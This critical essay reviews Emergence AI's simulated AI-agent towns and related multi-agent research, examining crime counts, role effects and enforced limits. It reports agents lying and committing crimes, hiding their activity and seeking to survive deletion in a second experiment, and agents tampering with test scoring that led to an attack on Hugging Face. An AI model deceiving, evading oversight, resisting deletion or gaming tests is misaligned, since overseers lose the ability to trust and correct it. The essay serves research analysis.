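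Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour may have run its course or that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation, from Emergence AI's web page, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, had committed 91 per cent of the violations, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion.

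Some of the emergent behaviour there was constructive. Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 of the town's actions, with four predictions to check later, and cited earlier work by Kade. It also built a brick monument to the dead agents. Nobody had assigned either project, although Lovely's role included preserving shared history.

### Counts that disagree

The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the paper does not explain the difference. Euronews (2026) reported that Claude agents contributed to the crime in that town, but the breakdown attributes only 3 of the 237 violations to them, about 1 per cent. The web page states that Claude-based "agents" adopted intimidation and theft, although only one of the two Claude agents did.

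Several smaller tallies conflict too:

- The breakdown is supposed to cover only punches, thefts and arsons, but one of Kade's three violations was a threat.
- Flora committed 28 arsons according to the breakdown and 56 according to the account of its quarrel with Kade. The second figure is exactly double the first, which suggests that someone counted each fire twice.
- The paper reports 12 verified deceptions in the mixed town, then attributes 10 to Gemini agents and 3 to Grok agents.
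- The paper describes approval in the Grok town as high, while the web page puts it in the middle range of 55 to 85 per cent.

One of the verified falsehoods may have been an honest mistake. The paper counts a statement about a resident called Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed. But agents in the mixed town had proposed creating Lux, and the town hall's records listed the proposal as implemented. An agent that trusted those records would have had good reason to believe that Lux existed.

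Press reports introduced further errors. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes "over 40 distinct virtual environments", apparently a misreading of the 40 or so places in each town.

None of this undermines the contrast between no crimes in one town and hundreds in another. It matters more for small differences, such as the rise from 0 to 0.04 per cent, which would be a third smaller if the threat were not counted.

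A larger weakness is that all the figures come from one "representative" run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the general outcome was the same, but they give no figures for the other runs, so readers cannot tell how much chance contributed. They also chose cheaper models, and they warn against using the results to rank models. Within those limits, the experiment is strong evidence that the choice of model mattered greatly in this particular town.

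Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people read the results. The company concludes on its web page that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning controls mathematically proved correct. Shivam Mishra reported the same message in an interview with the company's co-founder Satya Nitta for the business site Verdict. *Emergence coverage*, the company's list of press stories about itself, includes an October 2026 announcement of a record result in generating verified code. Emergence AI sells products close to the remedy it recommends, though that does not make its conclusion wrong.

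### What the designers wanted from a town

The bans on punching, theft and arson were stated objectives that agents could read, and the Claude agents never broke them. Each agent also had needs to satisfy, a role, and a general instruction to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment".

Emergence AI acknowledges that the environment as a whole had no goal, and no text described what a thriving town would look like. But the scorecard includes levels that Akkil and colleagues treat as signs of a healthy society, and these offer a standard for judging the three surviving towns. The table measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one agent has everything.

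| Indicator | Healthy level | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive | 10 or more | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Votes in favour | 55–85% | 98% | In range | About 55% |
| Possible relationships that agents declared | Over 40% | 36% | 48% | 38% |
| Available types of relationship in use | Over 50% | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Inequality of credits | Under 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Credits given per agent per day | Over 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 |

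The Claude town reached only one of these six levels, while the Gemini town, with 683 crimes, reached four. Few people would prefer to live in the Gemini town, so the levels leave out much of what "thriving" means. Akkil and colleagues did not rank the indicators or say how many crimes a livelier economy would be worth, so two people could read the same scorecard and disagree about which town did best.

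The researchers had a different goal, which was to show that long simulations reveal things that short tests miss. All five towns served that goal, including those where everyone died. Similarly, the segregation in Schelling's simulated city supported his argument, though it didn't benefit the residents.

### Emergence World 2

In September 2026 Emergence AI announced a second experiment, in which seven identical worlds ran for 16 days on models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time the researchers staged shocks, such as phishing attacks and campaigns of false information. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the agents gave in to social pressure after the shocks, developed a language that human observers found hard to understand, and tried to hide what they were doing. In one scenario they accepted false information from other agents without checking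 it and voted to "kill" one of the group. When they thought people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

These striking reports come from the press and lack counts showing how common each behaviour was. To attribute a behaviour to a shock, researchers would also have to compare each world with a matching one that had no shock. In the first experiment, agents could already delete one another by vote. If the second kept that rule, agents that voted to kill were using a power the designers had given them rather than inventing one.

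### Separating the agents from the set-up

All five towns had the same roles, so the roles alone cannot explain why the towns differed. They may still explain why some towns had so much conflict. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) measured how strongly a role description can affect agents. Four agents represent an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each makes one choice. The industrialist, for example, chooses whether to pollute. Joint action to protect the environment is a Nash equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and in the other 12 the equilibrium is for everyone to neglect it.

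Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran every scenario five times on each of four small models, with and without descriptions of the roles' motives, and with and without a table of payoffs. With the descriptions, agents almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see that it had the highest payoff. With the payoffs but not the descriptions, the two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time. Mistral and Llama did not reach it under any condition.

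In the scenarios where protecting the environment paid, the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching an equilibrium fell from 96.1 to 16.6 per cent when the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, so the Qwen agents had not simply started to follow the payoffs. Depending on which version of the prompt they saw, someone could have concluded that the model was committed to protecting the environment or that it was poor at strategy. Llama's agents behaved almost the same in every version.

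A role's effect therefore depends on the model, and Emergence World shows signs of this. In every town, Anchor's instructions were to manufacture conflict. It threw a punch within hours in the Grok town but committed no crimes in the Claude town. No town ran without roles, so the experiment cannot show how a Grok agent would behave without one.

The network of contacts is also part of the set-up. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that repeatedly met in pairs and each chose one of two words, trying to match. To keep costs down, they used tables of how likely each of four models was to choose each word, given its last five meetings, instead of calling a language model at every meeting.

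In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When all agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in at least 95 per cent of runs. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

The network had a larger effect on how easily a minority could overturn an agreed word. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the other word. In a network where a few agents had many contacts, the added agents typically had to make up 3 per cent of the population to overturn the agreed word if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions. In Emergence World, agents met wherever their errands took them, so moving the library or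 the town hall might have changed who influenced whom.

A method from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, can test such suspicions one at a time:

1. The researchers build a world in which the outcome can move in either direction, and then fix it.
2. They write the suspected cause as a single sentence, such as a preference for integrated neighbourhoods, and record what effect they expect.
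3. They run the world with and without the sentence, keeping everything else the same, and repeat this with different models and wordings.
4. They read the agents' actions to see whether the effect came about in the expected way.

They tried 23 such sentences in four simulated worlds, which modelled segregation, shared funds, polarised opinions and the spread of cooperation. Twelve had a clear effect in the predicted direction. Different ways of saying that an agent disliked inequality moved contributions to a shared fund in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the agent's description could change its effect.

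The fourth step exposed wrong explanations that would otherwise have looked correct. In the world about the spread of cooperation, contributions sometimes changed in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so the sentence's effect could not have come from imitation. Kade's record serves the same purpose in Emergence World, because the thefts in it came straight after the fires.

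Applied to Emergence World, the method suggests several experiments:

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The company of other models | Keep the Grok agents in the same three roles and vary the model behind the other seven | Their violation rate changes with their neighbours |
| The roles | Run four mixed towns and rotate the models, so that each role runs once on each model | Crime follows the role and not the model |
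| Retaliation | Stage a fire at one agent's home in the Claude town | The agent steals or threatens |
| The hint that punching restores influence | Delete it from the prompt | Fewer punches in the Gemini and Grok towns |

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. In the shared-fund world, Liu and colleagues could identify the most powerful sentence from eight combinations of model and wording. Judging all five sentences correctly was harder, and even 268 combinations gave consistent verdicts only 94 per cent of the time. A tenfold fall like that of the Grok agents might be detectable with a handful of towns, but detecting a rise of 0.04 percentage points would take far more. Unlike Riedl's synergy, none of the eleven indicators directly measures how far agents' actions depend on one another.

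### Limits that the program enforces

Akkil and colleagues conclude from the towns that designers should also build limits into the environment, because a ban in a prompt works only as long as the model follows it. With such limits, the program checks certain conditions before a tool runs and blocks the action if they aren't met, whatever reasons the agent gives. The towns already had some of these checks. For example, an agent could vote only at the town hall, and certain joint activities needed the other agent's consent. The paper proposes stricter checks, such as signed permissions, alongside training, self-government and outside monitoring.

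To support this, the paper cites impossibility results about training and filtering, but those results leave designers more options than the paper suggests. The case for built-in limits holds without them. If the program has no command that can start a fire, no building burns in any run, with any model. This guarantee depends mainly on the code being correct, which engineers can check.

In Emergence World, however, the agents could change the program. They could vote to add tools they had written, subject to review by another language model, and to have the administrator change important settings. The guarantee would hold only if designers prevented the agents from changing the limits by vote.

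Limits of this kind also work best on actions that have their own tool. Agents sent the 18 false pleas of poverty as ordinary messages, and a program that blocked requests for credits would also block those from agents that really were about to die. The program could instead attach the sender's true balance to each request. Agents could already see roughly how many credits the others had, so the exact balance might not stop every lie, but it would make lies easier to detect. Payments are just as hard to restrict, because agents use the same tool for gifts, wages and bribes.

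The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what survival required, so no prohibition would have saved them. The program could recharge every agent automatically, but then the designers would learn nothing about the agents from their survival. Built-in limits can enforce the designers' stated bans, but they can do little to make a town thrive, especially since the designers did not define what thriving meant.

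Agents can do more harm when they have access to real systems. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. This led to a successful attack on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The designer of such a system cannot remove every dangerous tool, because the agents need to run code to do their work.

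Emergence AI did not test its proposal, because all five towns had the same limits. It could do so by rerunning the Gemini and Grok towns without the tools for punching, theft and arson. Recorded crime would fall to zero by definition, so the researchers would have to check whether threats, lies and votes to delete other agents had increased.
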